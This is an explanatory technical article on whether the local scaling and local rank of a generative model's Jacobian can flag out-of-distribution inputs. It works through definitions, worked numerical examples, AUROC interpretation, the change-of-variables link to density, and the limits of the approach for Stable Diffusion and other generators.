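# Whether local scaling and local rank of a generative model reveal out-of-distribution inputs

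## Generators, latent-sample pairs and the claim to be tested

A generative model is a machine-learning model that produces new examples resembling its training data, such as photographs or handwritten digits. Most such models use a trained function to turn a list of numbers into an image. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising data that comes from a different distribution from the training data. A model's output on such data deserves less trust, and often nothing in the output itself shows that there is a problem.

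In *What Secrets Do Your Manifolds Hold?*, Humayun, Amara and colleagues (2024) proposed that two measurements of the trained function give evidence about whether an input is OOD. Local scaling is how much the function stretches volume near the input. Local rank is the effective number of directions along which the function spreads its outputs near that input.

### Generators and learned manifolds

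The generator G is the trained function. It takes a latent vector z, or latent, and outputs a sample x. A colour image of 512 by 512 pixels consists of 786,432 numbers, so it is a point in a space of 786,432 dimensions. Latents usually have far fewer dimensions. A generator with d inputs can vary its output in at most d independent ways, so its samples form a thin curved sheet in the space of all images, just as a function of two numbers traces out a surface in three-dimensional space. This sheet, the set of all samples the generator can produce, is called the learned manifold.

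*Deep Generative Models through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis* (Loaiza-Ganem, Ross and colleagues, 2024) collects the arguments for the conjecture that high-dimensional data, such as images, lie on a surface of far fewer dimensions. Filling in pixels at random would in practice never produce a natural image, yet one can deform a natural image slightly and still have a natural image. Studies that estimate the dimension of common image datasets all put it orders of magnitude below the number of pixels.

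Several families of model fit this description. A variational autoencoder (VAE) trains an encoder, which maps a sample to a latent, together with a decoder, which maps the latent back to a sample. The decoder is the generator. A generative adversarial network (GAN) has no encoder, and its generator trains against a classifier that separates generated samples from real ones. A normalizing flow is an invertible generator. Each sample has exactly one latent, of the same length as the sample, and the probability density that the model assigns to the sample can be computed exactly.

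A diffusion model starts from pure noise and removes it over many steps, using a denoiser, a network trained to estimate a clean sample from a noisy one. If the steps add no randomness, as in the denoising diffusion implicit model (DDIM), the chain of steps is a fixed function of the starting noise, and Humayun and colleagues count it as a generator too. A latent diffusion model such as Stable Diffusion runs the diffusion in the latent space of an autoencoder, usually conditioned on a text prompt, and then passes the final latent through the decoder.

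With Stable Diffusion, one therefore has to specify whether one is measuring the decoder, the denoiser, or the whole chain from noise to image. Humayun and colleagues mostly measure the decoder, which receives the latent but not the prompt. The prompt affects the decoder's output only by changing that latent.

The picture of a thin sheet also does not fit some models. A flow can produce every point of the sample space, so strictly speaking no point lies off its manifold. For models that assign a density, "learned manifold" instead means the region where the model concentrates its probability. *The Data Manifold under the Microscope* (2026) similarly distinguishes latent-variable models, which fit a manifold explicitly, from denoising models, which fit one implicitly. It notes that how networks fit manifolds in practice remains unclear.

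### A disc of latents becomes an ellipse of samples

Suppose latents have only two coordinates, and we apply G to every point in a disc of radius 0.01 around some latent z. A smooth function is almost linear over such a short distance, and a linear function turns a disc into an ellipse. The ellipse is tilted and shifted in image space, but its shape shows how much G stretches or shrinks distances in each direction near z.

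The Jacobian is the matrix of this linear approximation. Its entries are the first derivatives of the generator's output with respect to its input, with one row for each number in the sample and one column for each number in the latent. Its singular values are the factors by which it stretches the disc along the axes of the ellipse. If they are 3 and 0.5, the half-axes measure 0.03 and 0.005, and the ellipse has 1.5 times the area of the disc. Local scaling is the logarithm of this area ratio. Local rank describes the shape of the ellipse. It is 2 for a circle and approaches 1 as one axis becomes much shorter than the other. The same definitions apply to longer latents, with a ball in place of the disc and an ellipsoid with more axes in place of the ellipse.

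### Two origins of a latent-sample pair

A latent-sample pair is a latent z together with a sample x. In a generated pair, z is either drawn at random or produced by a diffusion model, and x = G(z). Such an x lies on the learned manifold by construction, even if it is a poor image.

In an encoded pair, x comes first. Somebody supplies a photograph, the encoder assigns it a latent z, and the decoder turns z into a reconstruction G(z) that may or may not look like the photograph. The difference between x and G(z) is the reconstruction residual. (A GAN, having no encoder, needs some additional procedure to find a latent for a given image.)

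The Jacobian depends on z alone, so two photographs to which the encoder assigns the same latent have the same local scaling and local rank, even if the decoder reproduces one perfectly and mangles the other. The two measurements can therefore reveal that a photograph is out-of-distribution (OOD) only if the encoder puts such photographs in a different part of the latent space from familiar ones. They contain no information about the residual. A generated pair has no residual because x lies on the generator's manifold, so "OOD" must mean either that z is a latent the generator rarely receives or that x does not resemble the training data.

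Humayun and colleagues use pairs of both kinds. In one experiment, they decode points on a flat slice through the latents that Stable Diffusion produced for "a cat", "a dog" and "a fox". In another, they encode 20,000 photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection, and measure the decoder at the resulting latents.

### Three meanings of out-of-distribution

Researchers use "OOD" for at least three things: a point off the manifold, an image from a different dataset, and an image generated from an unusual prompt.

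Being off the manifold is a geometric property, and one can check it directly only where the true manifold is known. In a toy experiment with points in the plane, Humayun and colleagues counted an input as on the manifold if it lay within 0.05 units of the training data, and as off it otherwise. This rule measures distance from the training data, which matches distance from what the model learned to the extent that training succeeded.

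The foreign-dataset meaning is simpler to apply. One trains a model on one collection of images and tests whether a score separates that collection from another. But a foreign image need not be geometrically remote. A model of dog photographs may well be able to generate something very like a dog photograph from another collection. Density can also mislead. In *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox*, Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024) note that models trained on relatively complex images commonly assign higher likelihood to images from simpler foreign sources, yet never generate such images. Their explanation is that a region can have high density but hold very little probability if its volume is small enough.

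For text-to-image models, the out-of-distribution (OOD) input may be the prompt. *Geometric Decoupling* (Liang, Chen and Lai, 2026) defines an OOD prompt as a photorealistic description of an ordinary object plus a structurally incompatible requirement, such as a chicken with teeth or a penguin flying high in the sky. Each OOD prompt is paired with a normal one that is meant to share its subject, composition and lighting. The printed examples do not fully follow this rule. The prompt for the toothed chicken includes "scientific illustration style", while the normal chicken is a photorealistic portrait on a farm, so a difference between the two images could be partly due to style.

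Liang and colleagues also observe that OOD prompts do not always produce outputs off the manifold of natural images. For example, a model can ignore the unusual part of a prompt about a penguin and draw an ordinary one. Whether the image is unusual therefore has to be established separately from whether the prompt is.

The meaning of "out-of-distribution" (OOD) varies even within a single paper. Besides the toy points, Humayun and colleagues treat as out-of-domain the regions of Stable Diffusion's latent space where the decoder returns broken images. They compare datasets from inside and outside the domain of a denoiser trained on CelebA-HQ, a collection of celebrity faces. They also describe ImageNet photographs with added blur or noise as OOD samples. A result for blurred photographs is weak evidence about images of flying penguins, so each finding has to be stated with the definition it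 relies on.

### How to read an AUROC

Researchers usually grade an OOD score by its AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of OOD items that a detector catches against the share of in-distribution items that it flags by mistake, as the threshold for flagging varies. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen OOD item has a higher score than a randomly chosen in-distribution item, with ties counting as half.

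If five in-distribution images score 2, 4, 6, 7 and 8, and two OOD images score 1 and 5, there are ten possible pairings. The OOD image has the higher score in two of them (5 against 2, and 5 against 4), so the AUROC is 0.2. An uninformative score would rank the OOD image higher in about half the pairings, giving an AUROC of about 0.5. In a large sample, it would not produce an AUROC as low as 0.2. Negating every score in this example raises the AUROC to 0.8.

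Liang and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.199 for local scaling on 500 normal and 500 OOD images from Stable Diffusion 3.5, and they label the result "fails". That label applies only to a detector that flags images with high scaling as OOD. Flagging images with low scaling instead would give an AUROC of 0.801 on the same images.

However, the user has to know in advance whether OOD images will score higher or lower. A score with an AUROC of 0.8 on one kind of OOD data and 0.2 on another is little help to someone who doesn't know which kind to expect. A score can also be informative when its AUROC is 0.5. If in-distribution images score 4, 5 and 6 and OOD images score 1, 2, 8 and 9, the AUROC is exactly 0.5, but flagging everything below 3 or above 7 separates the two groups perfectly.

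### The claim and its wording

Users can compute local scaling and local rank without the training images, because the Jacobian requires only the network (plus the encoder, for encoded pairs). This is useful because people who download a pre-trained model often do not have those images, and so cannot use the obvious test of whether an image is foreign to the model, which is to compare it with them. Part of Humayun and colleagues' motivation is that, without the training distribution, it is hard to explain why a model does well on some outputs and badly on others. A user would still need reference values, since a local scaling of −60 cannot be interpreted by itself, but samples from the model could supply them.

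An early form of the claim appeared in a workshop paper at ICML 2024. The abstract of *On The Local Geometry of Deep Generative Manifolds* describes the geometric properties as "distinct" for OOD inputs and suggests a "possible application" to detection. Amara, Farnadi and Havaei (2024) make a stronger claim in the version of the abstract on Google's research site, where they write that the influence of the training distribution on the geometry is "enabling us to perform out-of-distribution detection". They also present the method as a way to assess a model without its original training data or human evaluators.

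In the first version of *What Secrets Do Your Manifolds Hold?*, from August 2024, Humayun and colleagues stated that local scaling and local rank are "indicative" of whether a latent-sample pair is out-of-distribution. In the ICLR 2025 version, they claim more cautiously that the geometry on the manifold differs from the geometry off it and "can help distinguish the domain of a generative model". The word "indicative" remains in the abstract, but it now applies to aesthetics, diversity and memorization. The introduction still lists out-of-distribution detection among the applications.

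The two wordings need different evidence. The 2025 claim is about regions, so a difference between averages largely supports it. The August 2024 claim is about the individual pair, and averages can differ even when a single case reveals little. For example, the local scaling of 10,000 in-distribution and 10,000 OOD images might follow two bell curves of equal width, with centres a tenth of a standard deviation apart. A t-test, the standard check for a difference between two averages, would give a value of about 7, which puts the difference beyond reasonable doubt, but the AUROC would be only 0.53.

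## How local scaling and local rank are defined and computed

For one large class of networks, the linear approximation that turns a small disc of latents into an ellipse is exact throughout a region around almost every latent. *Understanding the Local Geometry of Generative Model Manifolds* (Humayun et al., 2024, original title) defines local scaling and local rank for this class. Stable Diffusion does not belong to it, and its Jacobian is too large to compute in full, so measuring its local scaling and local rank requires two further approximations.

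### Piecewise-linear generators

A neural network alternates affine steps with simple non-linear ones. An affine step multiplies its input by a fixed matrix and adds a fixed vector. Convolutions, skip connections and average pooling are all affine. The most common non-linear step is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which leaves a positive number unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero, so each neuron is either on or off. As long as no neuron switches, every step is affine, and a chain of affine steps is itself affine:

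G(z) = A z + b

The slope matrix A and the offset b depend only on which neurons are on. All latents that share an on-off pattern form one region of the latent space, so A and b are constant within a region. A changes abruptly at the border, where some neuron switches, but the output does not jump. Such a function is called continuous piecewise linear.

Balestriero, Paris and Baraniuk (2020) prove in *Max-Affine Spline Insights into Deep Generative Networks* that each region is a convex polytope (a polygon, if latents have two coordinates) and that the generator maps it to a flat polytope in the space of samples. The learned manifold is therefore a surface made of flat facets. A is the Jacobian of G at any latent z in the region, and b is G(z) − A z, so computing them doesn't require tracing the on-off pattern.

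For example, the generator G(z₁, z₂) = (4 ReLU(z₁), ReLU(z₂), 0) has two latent coordinates and three outputs. Its four regions are the quadrants of the plane. Where both coordinates are positive, it stretches one direction by 4 and leaves the other unchanged, so the singular values of A are 4 and 1. Where z₁ is positive and z₂ is negative, the second ReLU outputs 0, so the singular values are 4 and 0 and all outputs from this quadrant lie on a line.

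Large networks lose directions in the same way. Balestriero and colleagues show that a facet has no more dimensions than the latent has coordinates, and no more than any single layer can pass on. A ReLU layer with only three active neurons passes on at most three independent directions, however wide the other layers are. The leaky ReLU does not lose directions in this way, because it multiplies negative numbers by a small constant instead of replacing them with zero.

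### The two formulas

Let σ₁, …, σᵣ be the non-zero singular values of A. Then

local scaling = ln σ₁ + ln σ₂ + … + ln σᵣ

local rank = exp(−p₁ ln p₁ − p₂ ln p₂ − … − pᵣ ln pᵣ), where pᵢ = σᵢ / (σ₁ + … + σᵣ)

The first formula is the logarithm of the product of the singular values, which is the factor by which A multiplies volume. (Under further assumptions, this factor also affects the probability density of the samples.)

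In the second formula, pᵢ is the share of the total stretching that occurs along direction i. The expression inside the exponential is the entropy of these shares, which is largest when they are equal. The exponential converts the entropy into a count of directions, so the local rank is n when the stretching is split equally among n directions and less than n when it is split unequally.

A map with singular values of 4 and 1 multiplies area by 4, as does one with singular values of 2 and 2, so local scaling is ln 4 = 1.39 in both cases. The singular values' shares of their sum are 0.8 and 0.2 in the first case, which gives a local rank of 1.65, and 0.5 each in the second, which gives a local rank of 2.

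Local scaling also depends on units. Recording pixel values from 0 to 255 instead of from 0 to 1 makes every singular value 255 times as large. With 120 singular values, this adds 120 × ln 255, or about 665, to local scaling. Local rank does not change, because each singular value's share of the total stays the same.

### Singular values at or near zero

Suppose we replace the ReLUs in the small generator above with leaky ReLUs that multiply negative numbers by 0.000001. Where z₁ is positive and z₂ is negative, the singular values change from 4 and 0 to 4 and 0.000001. The outputs are almost identical, but local scaling drops from ln 4, or about 1.39, to ln 4 + ln 0.000001, or about −12.4, because the formula leaves out singular values of zero but includes tiny ones. Local scaling is therefore discontinuous. It falls without limit as a singular value approaches zero, then jumps back up when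 the value reaches zero. Local rank has no such jump and is 1.00 in both cases.

Tiny singular values are common in trained networks. In *Analyzing the Latent Space of GAN through Local Dimension Estimation*, Choi, Hwang and colleagues (2022) studied the mapping network of StyleGAN2, a GAN that produces photorealistic faces. This network transforms the initial noise into a 512-number code for the image. Its 150th largest singular value was about 0.005 of the largest, and its smallest was about a billionth of the largest. In a sum of natural logarithms, the smallest value contributes 20.7 less than the largest, so local scaling can depend heavily on directions that have a negligible effect on the output.

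Rounding errors make this worse. A computer usually returns a very small number for a singular value that is zero in theory, and the software's cutoff determines whether that number counts as non-zero.

### Exact, thresholded and effective rank

"Rank" can mean any of three quantities. Exact rank is the number of non-zero singular values. Thresholded rank is the number of singular values above a chosen cutoff. Effective rank is computed with the entropy formula, and Humayun and colleagues call it local rank. The table compares all three, with the cutoff set at 1% of the largest singular value.

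| Singular values | Local scaling | Exact rank | Thresholded rank | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 2 | 1.39 | 2 | 2 | 2.00 |
| 4, 1 | 1.39 | 2 | 2 | 1.65 |
| 4, 0.000001 | −12.4 | 2 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 4, 0 | 1.39 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 100, 30 | 8.01 | 2 | 2 | 1.72 |

Exact rank is of little practical use because it counts a direction a billion times weaker than the strongest as a full dimension. Thresholded rank ignores such weak directions, but it depends on the cutoff. Choi and colleagues estimated the dimension of StyleGAN2's code with a statistical test that separates signal from noise among the singular values. The test alone gave a dimension above 200, which they considered too high. They then discarded the smallest values before running the test, trying four cutoffs between 0.0005 and 0.01 of the largest squared singular value, and the estimate varied with the cutoff.

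To see which estimate was reasonable, they moved a code a fixed distance along each direction in turn and searched for the nearest code the network could produce. This nearest code tended to be further from the moved code when the direction was weaker, and the cutoff of 0.005 seemed to fall where the distance began to grow. Effective rank needs no cutoff, but it measures how concentrated the stretching is rather than counting directions. A value of 1.65 means the stretching is about as concentrated as it would be with 1.65 equal directions.

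Confusing these quantities leads to errors, and the appendix of the ICLR version contains two. Humayun and colleagues state there that local scaling is at most the largest singular value raised to the power of the local rank. A correct bound is

exp(local scaling) ≤ σ_max^r

where r is the exact rank and both sides count the same singular values. It holds because local scaling is the logarithm of a product of r numbers, none of them larger than σ_max. The printed version omits the exponential, and it has effective rank in place of r. Restoring the exponential is not enough. With singular values of 100 and 30, the product is 3,000. This is below 100² = 10,000, as it should be, but above 100^1.72, which is about 2,700.

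The bound allows local scaling to either rise or fall as local rank increases. Going from two directions to ten raises local scaling from 1.39 to 6.93 if every singular value is 2, but lowers it from −1.39 to −6.93 if every singular value is 0.5. Any correlation between the two measures therefore depends on the particular model and its units.

The other error is the statement that local rank differs by at most 1 between neighbouring regions. Crossing a border normally switches one neuron, which can change the exact rank by at most 1, but local rank is an effective rank and has no such limit. Consider a generator that copies ten latent coordinates to ten outputs and also adds 1,000 × ReLU(z₁) to the first output. The exact rank is 10 on both sides of the border at z₁ = 0. Where z₁ is negative, all ten singular values are 1 and the local rank is also 10. Where z₁ is positive, one singular value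 rises to 1,001 and the local rank falls to 1.07.

### Local complexity

Humayun and colleagues use a third measure, local complexity, which describes how quickly A changes around z. It goes back to Hanin and Rolnick (2019). *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* uses the density of linear regions near a point as a proxy for the network's complexity there. Counting these regions exactly is infeasible in high dimensions.

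Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk (2024), in *Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why*, count borders instead. They step a distance r forwards and backwards along each of a set of random perpendicular directions, then count the neurons whose input is positive at some of the resulting points and negative at others. The distance r must be small because the cluster of points deforms as it passes through the layers. In a network trained on small photographs, the deformation stayed low for r up to 0.014 but grew almost exponentially with depth for larger values.

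Values from different networks are hard to compare. According to *Are All Linear Regions Created Equal?* (2022), the density of regions rises steadily with model size, which makes it a poor proxy for a trained network's complexity. The term "local complexity" is not standard either. Patel and Montúfar (2024), in *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks*, define their own measure of region density, while Liang and colleagues use the term for how fast the direction of greatest stretch turns as z moves.

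### Networks with smooth activations

Stable Diffusion uses GELU, a smooth variant of ReLU, and attention layers, which multiply activations by one another. Neither is piecewise linear, so there are no regions with a constant A. The Jacobian J still exists at every latent z, and one can apply the same formulas to it, but it describes the generator only to first order. If G(z) + J h is used to predict the output at z + h, the error grows roughly with the square of the size of h.

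A linear approximation of f(z) = z² at z = 1, where the slope is 2, becomes less accurate as the step grows. For a step of 0.1, the predicted value is 1.2 and the true value is 1.21. For a step of 1, they are 3 and 4. In a piecewise-linear network, by contrast, the approximation is exact up to the border of the region and can fail beyond it.

Humayun and colleagues argue that the approximation is reasonable because smooth activations divide the latent space softly, keeping much of the piecewise structure, and because other researchers have found many image diffusion models to be close to linear locally. However, most of Humayun and colleagues' own measurements are of the decoder, not the diffusion model. Local scaling at a point is still correct under the approximation, since the Jacobian gives the exact change of volume for an infinitesimal ball, but a nearby latent is no longer guaranteed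 to have the same value.

### Measuring the decoder of Stable Diffusion

The decoder of Stable Diffusion v1.4 turns a latent of 16,384 numbers into an image of 786,432. Its Jacobian has almost 13 billion entries for every latent. Humayun and colleagues avoid computing it in full:

1. They generate a random matrix and convert it into W, a matrix of 120 perpendicular rows of unit length, each with 786,432 entries. They do this once and use the same W for every latent.
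2. For a given latent z, they treat W G(z) as the output. It consists of 120 numbers, each a weighted sum of all the pixel values.
3. They compute the Jacobian of these 120 numbers with respect to z. The result equals W A, and it has only 120 rows.
4. They find its singular values, of which at most 120 are non-zero.
5. They add up the logarithms to get local scaling, and apply the entropy formula to get local rank.

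They also tried building W from 50,000 generated samples, so that its rows followed the directions in which images vary most. This made a negligible difference to performance, and they kept the random version, which takes less compute.

W has 120 rows, so the measured local rank cannot exceed 120 for any decoder. As the paper notes, the singular values of W A approximate those of A if the rows of W span the directions in which A can move the output. If there are thousands of these directions, 120 random rows cannot span them. Standard randomised methods for computing singular values avoid this problem by building the projection from the matrix they approximate, whereas W is fixed.

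A random projection can turn a difference in local rank into a difference in local scaling. Suppose the decoder stretches by a factor of 1 along 2,000 directions at one latent and along all 16,384 at another. True local scaling is 0 at both, and the true local ranks are 2,000 and 16,384. After the projection, both local ranks are close to 120, but measured local scaling is more than 120 higher at the second latent because each of the 120 outputs combines changes from more directions.

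On Google's TPU v3 processors, computing local scaling and local rank together took 3,929 seconds for 1,000 samples, or about four seconds per sample. At that rate, 10,000 images would take about 11 hours. The appendix lists 173.1 hours for 100,000 samples, but the same rate implies about 109. Local complexity took only 113 seconds per 1,000 samples. A smaller W would save time but lower the maximum possible local rank.

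### Finite differences in a latent subspace

Liang and colleagues instead reduce the latent side of the Jacobian. They keep every pixel but use only P random perpendicular directions in the latent space, where P is much smaller than the number of latent dimensions. They run the generator once at z and once at z + εw for each direction w, where ε is a small number. Dividing the difference between the two images by ε estimates how fast the image changes along w. This takes P + 1 runs of the generator and no derivatives, but Liang and colleagues still consider it too slow for real-time use.

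The P estimates form the columns of a matrix J. The paper computes the eigenvalues of the P-by-P matrix JᵀJ, which are the squares of the singular values of J. Local scaling is half the sum of the logarithms of the positive eigenvalues. The paper gives neither P nor ε, though both affect the result. P sets the number of terms in the sum. If ε is too large, the step crosses region borders or curvature distorts the estimate, and if it is too small, rounding errors outweigh the difference between the two images.

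Squaring also makes small singular values harder to compute. Single-precision arithmetic keeps about seven significant digits, so once a singular value falls below roughly one three-thousandth of the largest, its square is lost in rounding error. The computed eigenvalue may then be slightly positive, which adds a large negative term to local scaling, or slightly negative, in which case the formula drops it. Rounding error can therefore cause the jump at zero described above.

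The eigenvalues that Liang and colleagues report are uneven. On average, the largest accounts for 58 to 60% of the total in the subspace, and the top five for about 85%. An effective rank computed from them would depend mainly on the few strong directions. Local scaling sums one logarithm per direction, so the many weak directions can dominate it. Its values also can't be compared between the two papers, because one sums over 120 combinations of pixels and the other over P directions in the latent space.

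## What theory says local scaling can and cannot show

In theory, local scaling can help find OOD inputs because it is linked to probability density. Where a generator stretches the latent space, it spreads its samples more thinly. Under certain conditions this link is exact, and high local scaling means low density. Common image generators do not meet several of these conditions. Even when all the conditions hold, the link applies only to samples on the learned manifold.

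### From stretching to density

Take a small region around a latent z, with volume V. If latents have density p_Z, the region holds a probability of about p_Z(z) V. The generator maps the region to a patch of the learned manifold with volume e^ψ V, where ψ is the local scaling at z. If no other latents map to this patch, it holds the same probability as the region. Dividing the probability by the volume of the patch gives the density of the samples, p_X:

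ln p_X(G(z)) = ln p_Z(z) − ψ(z)

This is the change-of-variables formula. *MaGNET* (Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk, 2022) proves it for piecewise-linear generators if every region's slope matrix has full rank and the learned manifold does not intersect itself. "Volume" here means volume along the manifold (area, if latents have two coordinates), not volume in the space of all images.

If latents are uniformly distributed, p_Z is constant and only ψ affects the density. Humayun and colleagues (2024) use this special case to justify local scaling. They call local scaling proportional to the negative log-likelihood, but the two are equal up to an added constant.

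Suppose that samples are single numbers: 49% lie evenly between 0 and 1, another 49% lie evenly between 9 and 10, and 2% lie evenly in the gap, which a continuous generator has to cross. If latents are uniform between 0 and 1, the generator stretches 49% of the latent range to a length of 1 for each cluster, a factor of 2.04. It stretches the remaining 2% to a length of 8 to cover the gap, a factor of 400. Local scaling is 0.71 in the clusters and 5.99 in the gap, so a high value correctly identifies the unusual samples.

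The 2022 paper also tested the formula by using it to even out a generator's samples. The method draws many latents uniformly, computes e^ψ for each, and then picks latents with probability proportional to e^ψ. If the formula holds, the chosen samples cover the manifold evenly. Humayun and colleagues tried this on a VAE trained on handwritten digits and counted how many generated digits fell close to each training digit. The counts reached several hundred under ordinary sampling but only about a dozen after the correction. They computed e^ψ from only the 30 largest singular values, so this result supports a truncated form of local scaling.

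The same method shows what high-scaling regions contain in a GAN trained on celebrity faces. It produced more people under 30, more bald heads and more hats, all of which the GAN seldom generates. It also produced more images that were not celebrity faces at all. A threshold on local scaling would flag the bald celebrities as well as these images, because both have low density.

The density in the formula is also the density of the model's samples, which matches the density of the data only if training succeeded. The 2022 paper lists this as a main limitation. It suggests checking for success by training several generators on different subsets of the data and seeing whether their manifolds coincide. *On the Geometry of Deep Learning* (2024) still lists such a test as an open question.

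### Gaussian latents, folds and lost directions

Most generators draw their latents from a standard Gaussian, not a uniform distribution. In two dimensions, its log density at distance r from the origin is −ln 2π − r²/2. The log density at distance 4 is therefore 8 lower than at the origin, which makes the density about 3,000 times lower. Local scaling does not include the latent density. If the generator stretches equally at both latents, their samples have the same local scaling even though their densities differ by that same factor. If local scaling is 5 lower at the outer latent, the outer sample looks more typical by local scaling, but its log density is still 3 lower.

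Omitting ln p_Z also matters for ordinary latents. With 512 independent Gaussian coordinates, ln p_Z has a standard deviation of 16 nats across random draws. For Stable Diffusion's decoder, the relevant p_Z is the distribution of latents that the diffusion model produces, and the decoder's Jacobian contains no information about it.

Folds cause a different problem, because a sample produced by more than one latent can have several values of local scaling, none of which gives its density. Suppose latents are uniform between −1 and 1, and G(z) is z for positive z and −4z for negative z. The latents 0.5 and −0.125 both produce the sample 0.5. Local scaling is 0 at the first and 1.39 at the second, so the formula gives densities of 0.5 and 0.125. The true density is their sum, 0.625.

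The formula fails where the generator loses a direction. The small ReLU generator from the previous section maps the quadrant where only the first latent coordinate is positive onto a line. A line has no area, so the density per unit area is infinite there. Local scaling is still 1.39, the same as where both coordinates are positive, because it omits singular values of zero. Humayun and colleagues also write local scaling as ln √det(AᵀA), which would be minus infinity in this quadrant. The two expressions agree only if A has full column rank.

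### Samples off the manifold

The formula gives the density of G(z). For an encoded pair, G(z) is the reconstruction, and the sample x may be something else entirely.

Suppose that samples are points in the plane, that G(z) = (z, 0), and that the encoder keeps only the first coordinate. The learned manifold is the horizontal axis. The encoder assigns z = 1 to both (1, 0), which lies on the manifold, and (1, 50), which lies far from it. The Jacobian of G at z = 1 has a single singular value of 1, so both samples have a local scaling of 0 and a local rank of 1. Both reconstructions are (1, 0), so the reconstruction residual has a length of 0 for the first sample and 50 for the second.

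A more sensitive encoder does not necessarily help. If it adds the two coordinates, (1, 50) gets the unusual latent z = 51. But G has the same Jacobian at 51 as at 1, so local scaling and local rank still do not change. To detect a foreign sample this way, the encoder must give it a different latent, and the generator must stretch space differently there. Ordinary training enforces neither condition, because it uses only familiar samples.

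A VAE's own likelihood does depend on the residual. If the decoder's output has Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1, the log-likelihood of x given z falls by half the squared length of the residual. For (1, 50), this is 1,250 nats. (Some of the detectors discussed later add a residual term for this reason.)

### Latents far from the training data

As z moves away from the origin along a ray, the slope of a piecewise-linear generator eventually stops changing, so the generator does not behave more and more strangely the further z is from the latents used in training. The generator has finitely many linear regions, and each is convex, so the ray passes through each region at most once and eventually stays in one. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, use this fact to explain why image classifiers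 can be very confident about inputs unlike their training data. In a classifier's final region, the score of each class changes linearly along the ray, so one score outgrows the rest and the classifier's confidence in that class approaches 100%. This happens in almost every direction, provided that no region's slope matrix has two identical rows.

A generator's Jacobian therefore stops changing far enough along the ray. Beyond that point, local scaling and local rank stay constant, even though the output G(z) may keep moving away from the training data.

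The result does not specify how far away the last border is. Hein and colleagues note that their theorem does not apply directly to images, because pixel values are bounded. Encoded latents might likewise never reach the outermost region, and local scaling can vary in any way before that region. The lemma also doesn't cover Stable Diffusion's decoder, which is not piecewise linear.

A more general problem is that training data do not determine the slope where there are no data. Consider two generators with a single latent coordinate:

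G₁(z) = z + 3 ReLU(z − 2)

G₂(z) = z − 0.75 ReLU(z − 2)

The generators G₁ and G₂ agree for every z up to 2, which covers 97.7% of standard Gaussian latents. If the training samples all come from that range, both generators fit them equally well. Local scaling is 0 for both in that range. Beyond 2, G₁ has a slope of 4 and local scaling of 1.39, while G₂ has a slope of 0.25 and local scaling of −1.39.

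Hauberg (2018), in *Only Bayes should learn a manifold*, analyses this problem using the metric JᵀJ, a matrix that converts small steps in the latent space into lengths and angles in the space of samples. Local scaling is half the logarithm of its determinant if J has full column rank. He first considers kernel regression, which predicts the sample at a latent from the training samples at similar latents. With unlimited noise-free data, it recovers the true metric near the data. Elsewhere the estimated metric depends on the choice of similarity function. With a Gaussian function, the prediction approaches a constant far from the data, so J approaches zero and local scaling falls without limit. Adding a linear term makes J approach a constant matrix instead.

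Hauberg argues that neural decoders behave much the same way. His test data lay on a circle, which he embedded with some noise in 1,000 dimensions. On a correctly learned manifold, the shortest path between two points would follow the circle. With an ordinary feed-forward decoder, the shortest paths were almost straight lines across the empty middle.

He attributes this to the preference for smooth functions that most training methods share. One common penalty, the average squared size of the Jacobian, keeps slopes small wherever the data do not require large ones. (Adding noise during training, as happens with a VAE's decoder, has approximately the same effect.) On this argument, latents without data nearby should have low local scaling, whereas the example of the two clusters predicted the opposite. Both can be right, because the outcome depends on how much of the latent space the gap occupies.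 If the gap is narrow in latent space, the decoder has to stretch it to get from one cluster to the other. If the gap is wide, or the latent lies beyond all the data, the decoder can be nearly flat. A detector that relies on local scaling would need a way to distinguish these cases.

### Adding the decoder's uncertainty

Hauberg and two co-authors had already proposed a remedy. Arvanitidis, Hansen and Hauberg (2017), in *Latent Space Oddity*, consider decoders that output a mean μ(z) and a standard deviation σ(z) for every number in the sample. The metric is then random, and its average is

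J_μᵀ J_μ + J_σᵀ J_σ

where J_μ and J_σ are the Jacobians of the mean and the standard deviation. The added term can only increase the determinant. If σ rises steeply as z leaves the data, volumes there become large regardless of what the mean does, and high local scaling becomes a deliberate warning sign.

An ordinary network does not provide such a σ, because it too is trained only where there are data. In a two-dimensional example, Arvanitidis and colleagues found that σ was sometimes high and sometimes low in regions without data. They also looked informally at public VAE implementations and found that many fix the variance at 1, which makes J_σ zero.

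Their solution is to model the precision, 1/σ², as a sum of bell-shaped bumps:

1. They encode the training data and group the resulting latents into clusters.
2. They place a bump at the centre of each cluster, with a width that depends on how spread out the cluster is.
3. They fit the heights of the bumps, which must be positive.

Far from every centre, the bumps fade and the precision approaches zero, so σ becomes large. In the example, the resulting volumes followed the data, unlike those from the standard network.

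Distances based on the new metric also improved clustering of handwritten digits. The F-measure, which scores agreement with the true labels, rose from 78% with ordinary latent distances to 94% for the digits 0, 1 and 2, and from 65% to 81% for 5, 6 and 9. These digits all came from the type of data the VAE had learned, so the experiment supports the metric near that data but does not test OOD detection.

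The remedy has two drawbacks for OOD detection. Placing the bumps requires the training data, which local scaling on its own does not. The metric also depends on σ only through its slope. The precision includes a small positive constant to prevent division by zero, so σ eventually levels off and the added term fades again. Very far from the data, σ would therefore indicate OOD inputs better than the volume does. Hauberg obtains a more stable result with Gaussian processes, which represent a distribution over functions that fit the data. Where there are no data, the slopes of these functions vary, and this variation adds a positive constant to the average metric, however far away the data are.

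### Relabelling the latent space

We can relabel the latents of a generator G without changing any sample. Let h be a smooth invertible map that gives each latent z a new label h(z), and let the new generator undo h and then apply G. If we also relabel the distribution of latents with h, the two generators produce exactly the same distribution of samples. But local scaling compares volume in the space of samples with volume in the latent space, so it changes wherever h changes volume in the latent space.

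In the two-cluster example, suppose we compress each cluster's latents to a length of 0.01 and expand the gap's to a length of 8.

| Labelling | Samples | Latent density | Stretch factor | Local scaling | Sample density |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | clusters | 1 | 2.04 | 0.71 | 0.49 |
| Original | gap | 1 | 400 | 5.99 | 0.0025 |
| New | clusters | 49 | 100 | 4.61 | 0.49 |
| New | gap | 0.0025 | 1 | 0 | 0.0025 |

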